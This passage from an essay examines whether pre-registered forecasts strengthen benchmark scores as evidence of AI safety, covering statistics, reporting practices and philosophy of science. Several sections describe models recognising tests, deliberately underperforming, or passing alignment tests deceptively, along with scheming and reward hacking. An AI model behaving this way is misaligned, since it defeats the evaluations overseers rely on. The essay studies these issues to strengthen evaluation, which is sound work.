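# Pre-registered predictions and reported scores as evidence that an AI model is safe

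## What is the difference between reporting a score and predicting it?

A developer can offer a reported score or a pre-registered prediction as evidence about the safety of an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Both use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that measures a model's abilities or behaviour. To report a score, the developer runs the benchmark on a new model and publishes the result. To predict a score, the developer records a forecast of the result, with a margin of error, in a dated record that nobody can alter, and then runs the benchmark. The final score may be the same either way. The question is whether the forecast makes that score better safety evidence, meaning an observation that should change one's confidence that a model will not cause serious harm in use.

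### Scores in safety reports

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, usually publish a system card with each release, which describes the model's risks, the tests the company ran and the results, many of them percentages. OpenAI's cards, for example, report on a benchmark called Challenging Prompts, which the company builds from real conversations in which an earlier model misbehaved. A grader marks the new model's answer to each prompt, and the card gives the share of answers that were not unsafe for each category of harm. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, converts these shares into rates of unsafe answers. Between GPT-5.2 and its successor GPT-5.4, the unsafe rate rose from 2.1% to 5.7% on prompts that invite hateful content and fell from 7.7% to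 zero on non-violent wrongdoing.

Figures of this kind inform decisions to release models. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the company uses one such measure, Challenging Prompts, "for system cards and launch decisions". The case for release is often a comparison with the previous model. Before GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra drew on a wider set of results and concluded that the model is "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios". These figures show that the new model did better than the old one on OpenAI's tests, but not what score anyone at OpenAI had expected.

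Reported scores also don't show how the company picked its tests. Carro, Burnell and colleagues (2026) complain in *PREP-Eval* that recent system cards from some of the largest developers give very little information about why they include a benchmark, or whether the developer ran others and left them out. A developer has a commercial interest in good scores, so a table of good scores could be the full record or a selection from it.

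### An invented example

Suppose a developer tests a new chat model on a benchmark of 5,000 prompts that might draw out harmful replies, and the model gives a harmful reply to 100 of them. The developer could simply report the 2% rate. Alternatively, it could have predicted a week before the test that the rate would be between 1.5% and 2.5%, and then published that forecast next to the result.

The forecast range is easy to confuse with the error bar on a score. The error bar describes how precisely the benchmark measured the model, and the developer can calculate it after the test from the score and the number of prompts. For a score of 2% on 5,000 prompts, treated as a random sample of prompts of that kind, the 95% margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points either way. The forecast range of 1.5% to 2.5% describes how much the developer claimed to know before the test.

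A prediction is narrow when its stated range is small compared with the range of results that were plausible beforehand. A forecast one percentage point wide is narrow if comparable models had scored anywhere from 0.5% to 10%, but not if they had all scored between 1.6% and 2.4%, because the forecast is then wider than the whole range of expected results.

### Pre-registration

Pre-registration means putting a prediction or an analysis plan in a dated, unalterable record before the outcome is known. Medicine adopted it because drug developers had an incentive to publish favourable trials and hide evidence that a drug had side effects or did not work. Carro and colleagues note that most jurisdictions now require trial methods and analysis plans in advance. Psychology adopted it later, in response to what researchers call the replication crisis. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*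 (Vaccaro, 2026) cites a large 2015 project in which 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results but only 36% of the repeat studies did. Vaccaro blames the crisis largely on researchers' freedom to make undisclosed choices about data, analysis and reporting.

Tests of AI models leave even more room for choosing a method after seeing the results. Vaccaro simulated an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to shift towards an irrelevant number, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt wording and other settings. Depending on the combination, language models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher who chose the combination afterwards could have published any of these three results.

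Some economists see little benefit in registering such experiments when a rerun costs a dollar and takes half a minute. Vaccaro replies that cheap reruns make it easy to search through many settings without disclosing the search, and that the final published code shows only the settings that worked. This reply is even stronger for a developer's own safety tests, because outsiders usually cannot rerun a private benchmark on an unreleased model.

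Registering an analysis plan differs from registering a predicted result. In a plan, researchers fix which models, prompts, grader and statistical test they will use, and which answers they will throw out. The invented developer could register a plan to run all 5,000 prompts with a named grader and publish whatever rate results. That would make the eventual 2% more credible as a measurement, since the developer could not have quietly dropped the worst prompts. But no result could prove the developer wrong, because the plan is compatible with every rate from 0% to 100%, while the forecast of 1.5% to 2.5% rules out nearly all of them. If the developer made that forecast without a plan and left the choice of grader open, it could keep adjusting the grader until the rate landed in the range.

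Published registrations differ in how much they predict. PREP-Eval is a protocol for registering plans. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a study of how the software around a model changes its safety scores, registered a margin of two percentage points within which two scores would count as equivalent. That margin determines how to interpret a result but doesn't predict one. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical information that language models leave out, registered hypotheses, at least one of which gave the direction of a correlation but not its size. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a study of AI agents that try to improve themselves, put numbers on some of its predictions. One was that a general monitor would come within 0.05 of a call made on the day when conditions changed, and would also beat a fixed schedule. The monitor did neither convincingly, and the paper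 lists the prediction as a failure.

Researchers can still depart from a plan they have registered, but readers can see where they did. The registered plan for *IatroBench* specified no system prompt (standing instructions to the model), but the study used a generic one. A table in the paper shows both and also records a registered check that nobody carried out. After registering, Gringras discovered that the questions he had chosen to test sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, did not test a safety property. He added a proper sycophancy benchmark in an addendum and kept the original questions as a control.

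A date stamp proves when someone filed a prediction, but not what they already knew. The hypothetical developer could run the benchmark privately on Monday, register "between 1.5% and 2.5%" on Tuesday and announce a successful prediction on Wednesday. Vaccaro's template has researchers attest that data collection has not begun and disclose their pilot runs, which discourages lying but can't prevent it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) ruled out advance testing by registering its protocol on March 25, 2026 for models that did not yet exist, then applying it to six that came out afterwards.

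When the outcome already exists, the best available substitute for a prediction made in advance is an outcome-blinded prediction, one fixed before the forecasters saw the outcome, though possibly after it occurred. Williams and colleagues use the term in OpenAI's attempt to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in real use. They filed their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release, and revised ones on April 20, when the model was already in use. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcome data until April 21. The March forecasts could not have drawn on data from real use, because there was none. The April forecasts offer a weaker guarantee, because readers have to take the team's word that nobody had looked at the data, though doing so seems reasonable here.

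### Three claims that the evidence might support

People who cite a test result as evidence of safety may be claiming that the model did well on the test, that the developer understands the model, or that the model will behave safely in use.

A reported score of 2% is about the most direct evidence possible that the model did well on this test, provided there is a standard for what counts as doing well. The forecast adds almost no support for that claim, because the model gave the same 100 harmful replies whether or not anyone predicted them.

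A developer can run a benchmark on a model it does not understand at all, so a score alone is almost no evidence of understanding. A narrow forecast that comes true is some evidence that the developer knew something, even if only that new models tend to score like their predecessors. This is so even when the score is bad. A developer that forecasts a harmful-reply rate between 29.5% and 30.5%, and then measures 30%, has shown at least as much understanding as the one that forecast 2%, even though a model with that rate should not be released.

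To conclude that the model will behave safely in use, both developers must also assume that test results carry over to the model's behaviour once people are using it. OpenAI's own figures show how far apart the two can be. GPT-5.4's unsafe rate was 5.7% on the challenging prompts about hate, while Williams and colleagues found hateful output in about 0.039% of replies in a large sample of ChatGPT traffic. Much of that gap exists because the prompts are meant to be hard, but a developer could still forecast the first rate perfectly and have no idea of the second. OpenAI made a related point about its own results six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), when it amended the section on alignment (whether the model acts as its developers intend) to warn that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

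A developer can shorten the chain of inference by forecasting how its model will behave in use, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4, instead of forecasting a benchmark score. The hypothetical developer forecast only a benchmark score on 5,000 prompts.

### Where the idea came from, and how common it is

The proposal to treat predictions as safety evidence is recent. In March 2023 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* that evaluators should judge how well developers understand their models as well as how the models behave. He considered prediction as one way to measure understanding but doubted it would be enough. In April 2024 Chan developed the idea in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organisation GovAI. He proposed a procedure he called a prediction evaluation, in which people use a model's results on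 earlier tests to predict its results on new ones, and a judge grades the predictions. Chan credits Hubinger's post in a footnote, and Williams and colleagues cite Chan.

AI safety evaluation has been slow to adopt pre-registration. Gringras called it "virtually non-existent" in the field in March 2026 and kept the phrase in his revision of October 1, 2026. He gives no count to support the claim, and taken literally it is no longer true. *IatroBench*, OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 and Gringras's own study are all counterexamples. Outside safety, *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its predictions, pass and fail criteria and exact prompts before testing three frontier models, and committed to leaving the original file unedited even if a flaw was found later. But Vaccaro and Carro et al. were both still arguing in 2026 that the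 field should adopt pre-registration, which suggests that it was not yet routine.

Pre-registration is probably rare in research papers but becoming less so. Registering a predicted number is rare, and most registrations are mainly plans or hypotheses. OpenAI's study is the clearest case of a frontier developer committing in advance to specific rates of harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers put such forecasts in their system cards, together with a later check of how they turned out.

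## What does a good score show, and how can it mislead?

Most developers publish scores without forecasts, and there is a good case for relying on scores, because they come from observing whether the model does what people worry about. If people fear that a chat model will help someone build a weapon, the developer can send it 1,000 requests for such help and count the harmful replies. The count is informative even if nobody understands why the model refuses.

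### What a run with no failures shows

A large test also puts a limit on how often the model fails. Suppose the model has the same probability p of failing on every prompt, independently of the others. The probability of no failures in n prompts is then (1 − p)^n. If there are no failures, the 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. For 1,000 prompts, the limit is about 0.3%. If the true failure rate were higher, a test of that size would have no failures less than one time in twenty.

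*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this bound to public safety benchmarks. A clean run on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, gives an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate. For common harms this is strong evidence, because a model with a true failure rate of 1% would get through all 520 prompts without a failure only 0.5% of the time. But a clean run hardly distinguishes a rate of 0.1% from zero, because a model with that rate would still have no failures 59.4% of the time. With a rate of 0.01%, it would have none 94.9% of the time.

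Detecting rare harms requires far larger tests. A limit of 0.3% still allows up to 3,000 harmful replies per million. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 prompts, but the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has only 2,100. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that even their own much larger samples have this problem, because a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of one million.

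The calculation also assumes independent trials, which is rarely quite true. Benchmarks often include many prompts written from one template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the rest. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so a thousand prompts give about as much information as 294 independent ones. The upper limit then rises from 0.3% to about 1%. Kaur describes the correction as a rough guide.

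Developers do not always publish enough data for readers to make such corrections. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model, reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a reply more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for that per-prompt rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt, and the card did not give the number of harmful replies among all 1,640, so readers cannot work out the rate per reply, which is the rate that matters to users.

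Finally, the bound holds only for inputs like those tested. A model could pass every test and still fail on almost every request in a language that the benchmark leaves out. Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. Benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. A low failure rate on such a benchmark therefore can't simply be read as a failure rate in use. This doesn't show that the benchmarks are bad, because they are meant to imitate attackers rather than ordinary users, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

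### Choosing the snapshot that passes

Developers save many versions of a model, called snapshots, during training and often run the same tests on each. If they keep adjusting and retesting until a snapshot passes, the released model is guaranteed to have a passing score. If each unsafe snapshot has a 5% chance of passing by luck and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64%. Snapshots of one model resemble each other, so the real figure would be different, but the chance of a lucky pass still grows with the number of attempts. Training can also teach the model to behave well only on the tested cases.

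Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, released in May 2025, described running the same tests on many snapshots of the model and using the results to guide training. One critic inferred that Anthropic's unstated rule was to keep training until the model passed enough tests, then release it. The critic argued that the card would have looked much the same if the model's good behaviour were only shallow, or if the model were deceptive and recognised the tests.

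Anthropic staff who had worked on the assessment disputed this account. They said that they had not trained the model against a fixed set of alignment tests, and that when they had relied heavily on one test during training, they gave more weight to others. One of them argued that the snapshots were reassuring, because a deceptive model would probably have slipped up earlier in training. They also said that the alignment assessment was never meant to prove the model safe, and that Claude 4 was safe to release because it lacked the ability to cause a catastrophe.

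This is a fair defence of the release, but it does not resolve the statistical problem. The staff conceded that they had not kept any test back until the end. One also accepted that the problem would return in another form if a developer kept revising a model until its best testers could no longer make it misbehave. The obvious remedy is to hold some tests back and run them once, after training is over. Even this is hard in practice, because a developer whose model fails the final test will want to fix it and try again.

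### Choosing how to score

A developer can also change a score without changing the model. Gringras gave models the same safety questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, and on most of his safety benchmarks the score changed by about 5 to 20 percentage points. On questions about sycophancy, GPT-5.2 came first in the multiple-choice version and Claude Opus 4.6 in the open-ended one, so either developer could have picked a format in which its own model won. Part of the gap may come from the grading, because software matched the multiple-choice answers to a key while another model judged the open-ended ones. When Gringras rescored replies with a simple keyword search for refusals, he found that using this method would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of his five exploratory findings. Developers can also change the score through their choice of harness, meaning the software,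 tools and settings through which a model takes a test.

Some headline measures give a good score to a model that uses no judgement. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of AI agents at work and decides whether each is unsafe. Its main measure, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" answers that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time, which gives it an F1 of 0.690. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. On balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, the same program scores 0.5, the same as random guessing.

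An easy test format can hide a real difference between models. OpenAI's report on o3 gave o3 and its predecessor, o1, the same score of 59% on a virology troubleshooting test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that OpenAI had asked the models to pick a single right answer. When the test's makers used their own harder format, which requires every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The makers published their recommendation to use the harder format after the o3 report, so OpenAI did not necessarily choose the easier one to make o3 look good.

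No single format or grader is correct for every purpose, so a developer can reasonably choose one. The developer can show that the choice made little difference by also publishing the results under the alternatives. Gringras, for instance, reran part of his analysis under 384 combinations of choices.

### Failing to draw out an ability

On tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking, a low score suggests that the model is safer. Developers therefore have a reason not to try too hard at elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability, for example by giving it suitable tools, clear instructions and several attempts. If a developer does this badly, the model looks safer than it is.

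*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives several examples of a company's reported score being lower than another result on the same test. Meta's model scored 5% on a set of cyber tasks, and other researchers raised the score to 100% with better elicitation. Google DeepMind reported about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills and later recalculated the result as about 0.72 by allowing for multiple attempts. Anthropic got 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 on another set of research tasks, on which the evaluation organisation METR had already got 0.51 from the same model, though Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's.

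Stein-Perlman admits to cherry-picking these cases, which involve models that are now old. They show how large the error can be, but not how common it is. A flawed test can also lead to the right conclusion. Stein-Perlman accepts that Meta's model did not have dangerous cyber abilities, but argues that Meta's results could not have established this.

A developer can check its elicitation methods by trying them on a model known to have the ability being tested. If the methods bring out the ability in, say, 90% of attempts on that model, failing to find it in the new model is some evidence that the new model lacks it. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their methods succeed on them. The check fails if the new model, unlike the reference model, deliberately underperforms when it recognises a test.

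### Safety benchmarks that measure general capability

Some safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is, so a developer can train a larger model, watch its safety score rise and announce progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) named this practice in *Safetywashing* and tried to measure how far safety benchmarks allow it. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and reduced them to one capability score per model. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models' test results. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability.

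MT-Bench grades conversations by how well they match human preferences, and researchers used it as a test of alignment. Its scores had a 78.7% correlation with capability, higher than the 67.5% average correlation between the capability tests themselves. MT-Bench was therefore of little use for judging whether a developer had done anything for safety beyond making a more capable model.

Later results are more mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to take unsafe actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general ability. Wang and colleagues found that the correlation can depend on the measure even within one benchmark. Across 20 models, the F1 score on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records that a model correctly judged safe had a correlation of only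 0.16. With the first nine models alone, the second correlation was 0.85, so correlations from a handful of models are not very reliable. Wang and colleagues call their whole analysis exploratory because they planned later stages after seeing earlier results.

Greater capability can also lower a safety score. In the same study, models that scored better on tests of knowledge tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that came last at recognising safe records on R-Judge, scored as the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks. AgentHarm's main score measures how much of each task the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails can score as well as one that refuses. This may partly explain the small model's good result, though Wang and colleagues did not test it.

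As Ren and colleagues say, a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good. When the correlation is high, the improvement can still be real, because a more capable model probably does cause fewer accidents. But it could also do more damage if someone misused it, and a benchmark that measures only accidents won't show this danger.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. A model that recognises tests could behave well in them and differently in use, so its score on even a very large benchmark could be misleading.

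Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. For each traditional test, the model labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of the transcripts from real use. It seems to have relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the real transcripts it mistook for tests came from people doing homework or trying out the model.

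These figures show how well the model can detect a test when asked, which is different from noticing one unprompted. In tests for scheming, where a model covertly pursues its own goals, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned in 26.8% of cases that its alignment was being evaluated. The rate was 1.2% in tests for reward hacking, where a model games the scoring instead of doing the task, and 0.018% in real traffic. The researchers found no such remarks in tests of ability. The comparison also left out Challenging Prompts, which come from real conversations, so it is unclear how easily the model would recognise those as tests.

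It is harder to show that recognising a test changes what a model does. For *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests to 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the requests. Telling the models in the prompt that a grader would assess the response lowered compliance to 13.2%, as one would expect if models behave better under observation. But telling them that the situation was real lowered it even more, to 12.2%.

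Nayan and colleagues conclude that a model will, at best, behave as safely in use as its test scores suggest. Their results support the weaker claim that cues about the setting change behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. A model's skill at spotting tests was also mostly unrelated to their other measures of awareness. The models they tested were much smaller than frontier models, which may react differently.

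One response is to make tests that look like real use. Williams and colleagues took real conversations and had the model write a new last reply. The detector labelled only 5.12% of the results as tests, almost the same share as for real traffic. This works for ordinary conversations but helps less with dangerous requests that seldom occur in them.

### What published reports leave out

Readers of a system card could allow for many of these problems if they knew enough about the tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for what a report should contain, initially for benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons. Its 28 criteria cover matters such as the number of questions, the grading, the elicitation and the performance of human experts. Under the standard, developers should also state what result would have proved their conclusion wrong, whether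 they registered that condition in advance, and how they expect models to perform in the near future. The criteria measure the quality of the reporting, not of the tests, so a report on a bad test could still rate highly if it documented the test fully.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025 and among the most detailed of the time. All three missed the same seven criteria, though the developers could not have been following STREAM, which came out later. The reports didn't include example questions, fully describe elicitation or specify a concrete result that would have overturned their conclusions. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues compared it with human experts, using scores from other publications, the model beat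 the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest.

Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. Kaur calls this review preliminary.

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that the claims with the most serious consequences are often the hardest to check, which reverses the usual scientific rule. They want NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to make authors release their test materials or, if those are dangerous, show them to reviewers in confidence. Authors who can do neither could still describe their results, but could not use them to claim that a model is safe enough to release. Developers have good reason to keep some tests secret, since a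 published set of weapons questions could help an attacker or end up in the next model's training data, but confidential review answers most of that concern.

### Which weaknesses could a prediction repair?

Registering a prediction would help most with the problem that developers can choose how to score their results, provided that the developer also registers its analysis plan. The developer could also register the score at which it would refuse to release the model, a condition that Reed and colleagues found missing from all three reports. A forecast range alone would not set this condition, because a developer can expect a bad score and release the model anyway.

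A prediction would help with the selection of snapshots only if the developer had held back some tests. It could then use results from the other tests to forecast the score on the held-back ones. A score much worse than the forecast would suggest that the model had learned to pass the other tests without becoming safer in general. If the developer instead forecast the score on tests it had already run on 20 snapshots, an accurate forecast would show very little.

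Pre-registering predictions mostly can't fix weak elicitation. A developer that tests every model badly can forecast a low score, get one, and appear to understand its model. A forecast also doesn't change what a benchmark measures. If a safety benchmark actually tracks general capability, a correct forecast only shows that the developer predicted capability correctly.

The same goes for evaluation awareness when the prediction is about a test, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test may be very predictable in tests. A forecast of behaviour in use, like OpenAI's for GPT-5.4, could show whether the model behaves differently outside tests, but only once people are already using the model. Forecasting also doesn't make up for too few trials. After 1,000 prompts with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is still 0.3%.

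## Why might a narrow prediction that comes true count for more?

The usual argument for forecasting a benchmark score comes from the philosophy of science. It holds that a theory gains little support from a result that nearly every theory would allow, and much more from correctly predicting a result that would otherwise have been surprising. Here, the theory is the developer's beliefs about how the model behaves and why, and the result is the benchmark score. A forecast still cannot fix most of the benchmark's weaknesses.

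### Risky predictions

Popper (1957), in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, traced his version of this view to Austria in 1919, when his friends admired the theories of Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler for seeming to explain everything. Popper came to think this was a weakness. He once told Adler about a child who did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings, and Adler explained the case at once without having seen the child. Popper also gave the example of a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. On Adler's theory, both men feel inferior; the first needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and the second that he dares to attempt a rescue. If the theory fits whatever anybody does, fitting one more case is no reason to believe it.

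Einstein's theory of gravity implied that the sun bends passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), which astronomers could check during an eclipse. Popper argued that this prediction was risky because a clear finding of no bending would have refuted the theory. He admitted in a footnote that older physics could account for about half of the effect, so finding some bending would not have been enough unless the amount was right. He concluded that a confirmation should count only if, without the theory, people would have expected a result that contradicts the theory. He compared vague predictions to a soothsayer's trick because they can hardly fail.

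A developer can make a vague safety claim fit very different results. Suppose it claims that its chat model is "robustly safe", then measures a harmful-reply rate of 2% and takes this as confirmation. If the rate had been 8%, it could have said that the prompts were unusually hard. That excuse would be much harder to make if the developer had predicted a rate between 1.5% and 2.5%.

Refuting a theory is more complicated in practice than Popper made it sound. One set of photographs from the 1919 eclipse appeared to contradict Einstein, but the astronomers discarded it because the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Historians and philosophers still disagree about how good their reasons were. Every prediction depends on assumptions about the instruments as well as on the theory, so a developer whose forecast fails may be right to blame a faulty grader.

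### Predicting a number

In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, the psychologist Paul Meehl (1967) argued that his field's tests of its theories were far too easy. He pointed out that psychologists usually predicted only a direction, for example that one group would score higher than another. But almost any two groups differ at least slightly on almost anything. Meehl and a colleague had data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high school seniors, covering 45 miscellaneous variables such as birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking. They found a statistically significant relationship in 91% of the possible pairs of variables.

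If there is always some difference, a worthless theory that predicts its direction will be right half the time. Meehl compared this to a weather theory that correctly predicts rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April. Better experiments make such a theory more likely to pass. A small, noisy study will often miss a real difference, but with a large enough study, the theory's chance of getting a significant result in its favor rises to about one half. In physics, where theories usually predict a number, greater precision makes a false theory less likely to pass, because a narrower range of results agrees with the prediction.

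If a developer predicts only that its new model will be safer than the old one, it has about an even chance of being right on a large enough benchmark, even if it knows nothing about its models. Its chance is better if new models generally improve. A narrower prediction is harder to get right by luck. Suppose the developer forecasts that exactly 2% of the model's responses will be unsafe, and counts any result within the benchmark's margin of error as a success. With 5,000 prompts, the margin is about 0.4 percentage points either way. If the rate could equally well have been anywhere from 0 to 20%, a guess would succeed about 4% of the time. With 500,000 prompts, the margin shrinks to about 0.04 points, and a guess would succeed about 0.4% of the time.

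Meehl thought most psychological theories were too undeveloped to predict exact numbers. In a later paper, *Appraising and Amending Theories* (Meehl, 1990), he recommended predicting ranges and the shapes of curves as a compromise. He also returned to the example of weather forecasts. Correctly predicting that it will rain at some time next April is uninteresting. Naming the five days on which it rains is far more impressive, and giving the amount of rain on each day is more impressive still. If all sets of five days in April are equally likely, a guess has a one in 142,506 chance of being right. Meehl said such a success would be a "damn strange coincidence" if there were no truth in the theory.

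Meehl also wanted to give credit for near misses. He thought the size of an error should be judged mainly against the range of results that were reasonable beforehand. Suppose that range was 0 to 20%, and the developer forecasts 1.5% to 2.5% but measures 2.8%. The forecast missed by 0.3 points, which is only 1.5% of the range. By Meehl's standard, this near miss may support the developer's theory more than a successful forecast of "below 10%" would.

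### Could the test have gone the other way?

Many theories have free parameters, which are numbers that researchers set to suit the data. With enough of them, a theory can fit nearly anything. The psychologists Roberts and Pashler argued in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000) that a close fit between such a theory and the data is therefore poor evidence. A reader also needs to know which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, and whether any of them was ever likely.

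The invented developer can answer all of these questions. Its forecast excludes every rate outside 1.5% to 2.5%. The measured rate is 2%, with a margin of error that runs from about 1.6% to 2.4%, so the data fit the forecast fairly firmly. If the benchmark had only 200 prompts and four harmful replies, the rate would still be 2%, but the 95% interval would run from about 0.8% to 5%, and the match would be much weaker evidence. Comparable models had scored anywhere from 0.5% to 10%, so a result outside the forecast was quite possible. If the developer had published only the 2% and said that it fitted the company's understanding of the model, it would have answered only the question about how firm the data are.

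Roberts and Pashler said they knew of no lasting theory in psychology whose early support had come mainly from good fits. Rodgers and Rowe offered six counterexamples, three of them from outside psychology, including Kepler's work. In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler answered that in those three cases anyone could see which data would have contradicted the theory, so those cases were examples of good practice. They considered the three psychological examples flawed. The exchange suggests that a good fit can support a theory, but how much support it gives depends on whether a bad fit was plausible.

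The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2024) has turned this idea into a general standard, under which we have no evidence for a claim if little or nothing has been done that would have exposed its flaws. On her account, a claim passes a severe test only if it would probably have failed the test had it been false. The philosopher Wesley Salmon gives an example. Suppose someone claims that every loose object in an aeroplane cabin slides backwards when the plane accelerates. Watching another suitcase slide backwards is a weak test, because suitcases do so whether or not the general claim is true. Watching a helium balloon is a much better test, because objects lighter than air tend to move the opposite way. Similarly, a developer can test its theory better with a benchmark on which the theory and the ordinary expectation predict different results.

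### Measuring the support

A Bayes factor turns these ideas into a number. It is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another:

Bayes factor = P(observation | theory) / P(observation | rival)

A reader multiplies the odds they gave the theory before the observation by the Bayes factor to get their new odds. A factor of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose the developer's theory gives a 90% probability to a harmful-reply rate between 1.5% and 2.5%. Under the rival hypothesis, every rate between 0 and 20% is equally likely. The forecast range is one percentage point wide, so the rival gives it a probability of 1/20, or 0.05. If the rate turns out to be 2%, the forecast is correct, and the Bayes factor in favor of the theory is 0.90/0.05 = 18. A reader who had given the theory a 10% chance against this rival, or odds of 1 to 9, should now give it odds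 of 18 to 9, or a 67% chance.

If the developer had instead forecast a rate between 0 and 10%, its theory might have given that range a probability of 99%. The rival gives it 50%, so a correct forecast would favor the developer's theory by a factor of only about 2, and the same reader's confidence would rise from 10% to 18%. A factor of 2 is also the most that Meehl's predictions of direction can achieve, since a worthless theory gets them right half the time.

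A forecast of "below 5%" does little better. The rival gives it a probability of 25%, and no probability can exceed 100%, so the factor is at most 4. If the developer tested one snapshot after another until one scored below 5%, the factor falls to about 1, because the released model would have passed whether the theory was right or wrong. Selection also weakens the narrow forecast. Among snapshots that score below 5%, the rival spreads its probability over five percentage points instead of 20, so it gives the range from 1.5% to 2.5% a probability of 20%, and the factor falls from 18 to 4.5.

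A narrow forecast also counts against the developer's theory when it fails. The probability of a rate outside the range is 10% under the theory and 95% under the rival, so a miss favours the rival by a factor of 9.5. This discourages developers from overstating their confidence. If a developer claimed to be 99% sure of its range instead of 90%, the factor in its favour after a hit would rise only from 18 to 19.8, while the factor against it after a miss would rise from 9.5 to 95.

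Several correct forecasts can together be strong evidence even if each is weak. Ten correct predictions of direction, each with a factor of 2, would give a combined factor of 1,024 if they were independent, but forecasts about one model seldom are. A model that has become more cautious will probably improve on all ten safety benchmarks, so ten correct predictions may be little stronger as evidence than one.

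Not everyone quoted here would accept this calculation. According to Norton's *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, Popper denied that passing a test makes a theory more probable. He thought scientists discard the theories that fail and keep testing the others. Mayo (2019) also distinguishes a well-tested claim from a highly probable one, but her standard still ranks the developer's forecasts in much the same order. If the know-nothing rival is true, the forecast of 1.5% to 2.5% would fail 95% of the time, "below 5%" would fail 75% of the time and "below 10%" would fail half the time. If snapshots are selected until they pass, "below 5%" would almost never fail.

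### The choice of rival

The factor of 18 depends heavily on the rival forecast, and a developer can choose an uninformed one to impress people. In every row of the table, the developer's forecast gives 90% probability to the range from 1.5% to 2.5%, and only the rival forecast changes. The probabilities in the last two rows are assumptions.

| Rival hypothesis | Probability it gives to 1.5–2.5% | Bayes factor for a correct forecast |
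|---|---|---|
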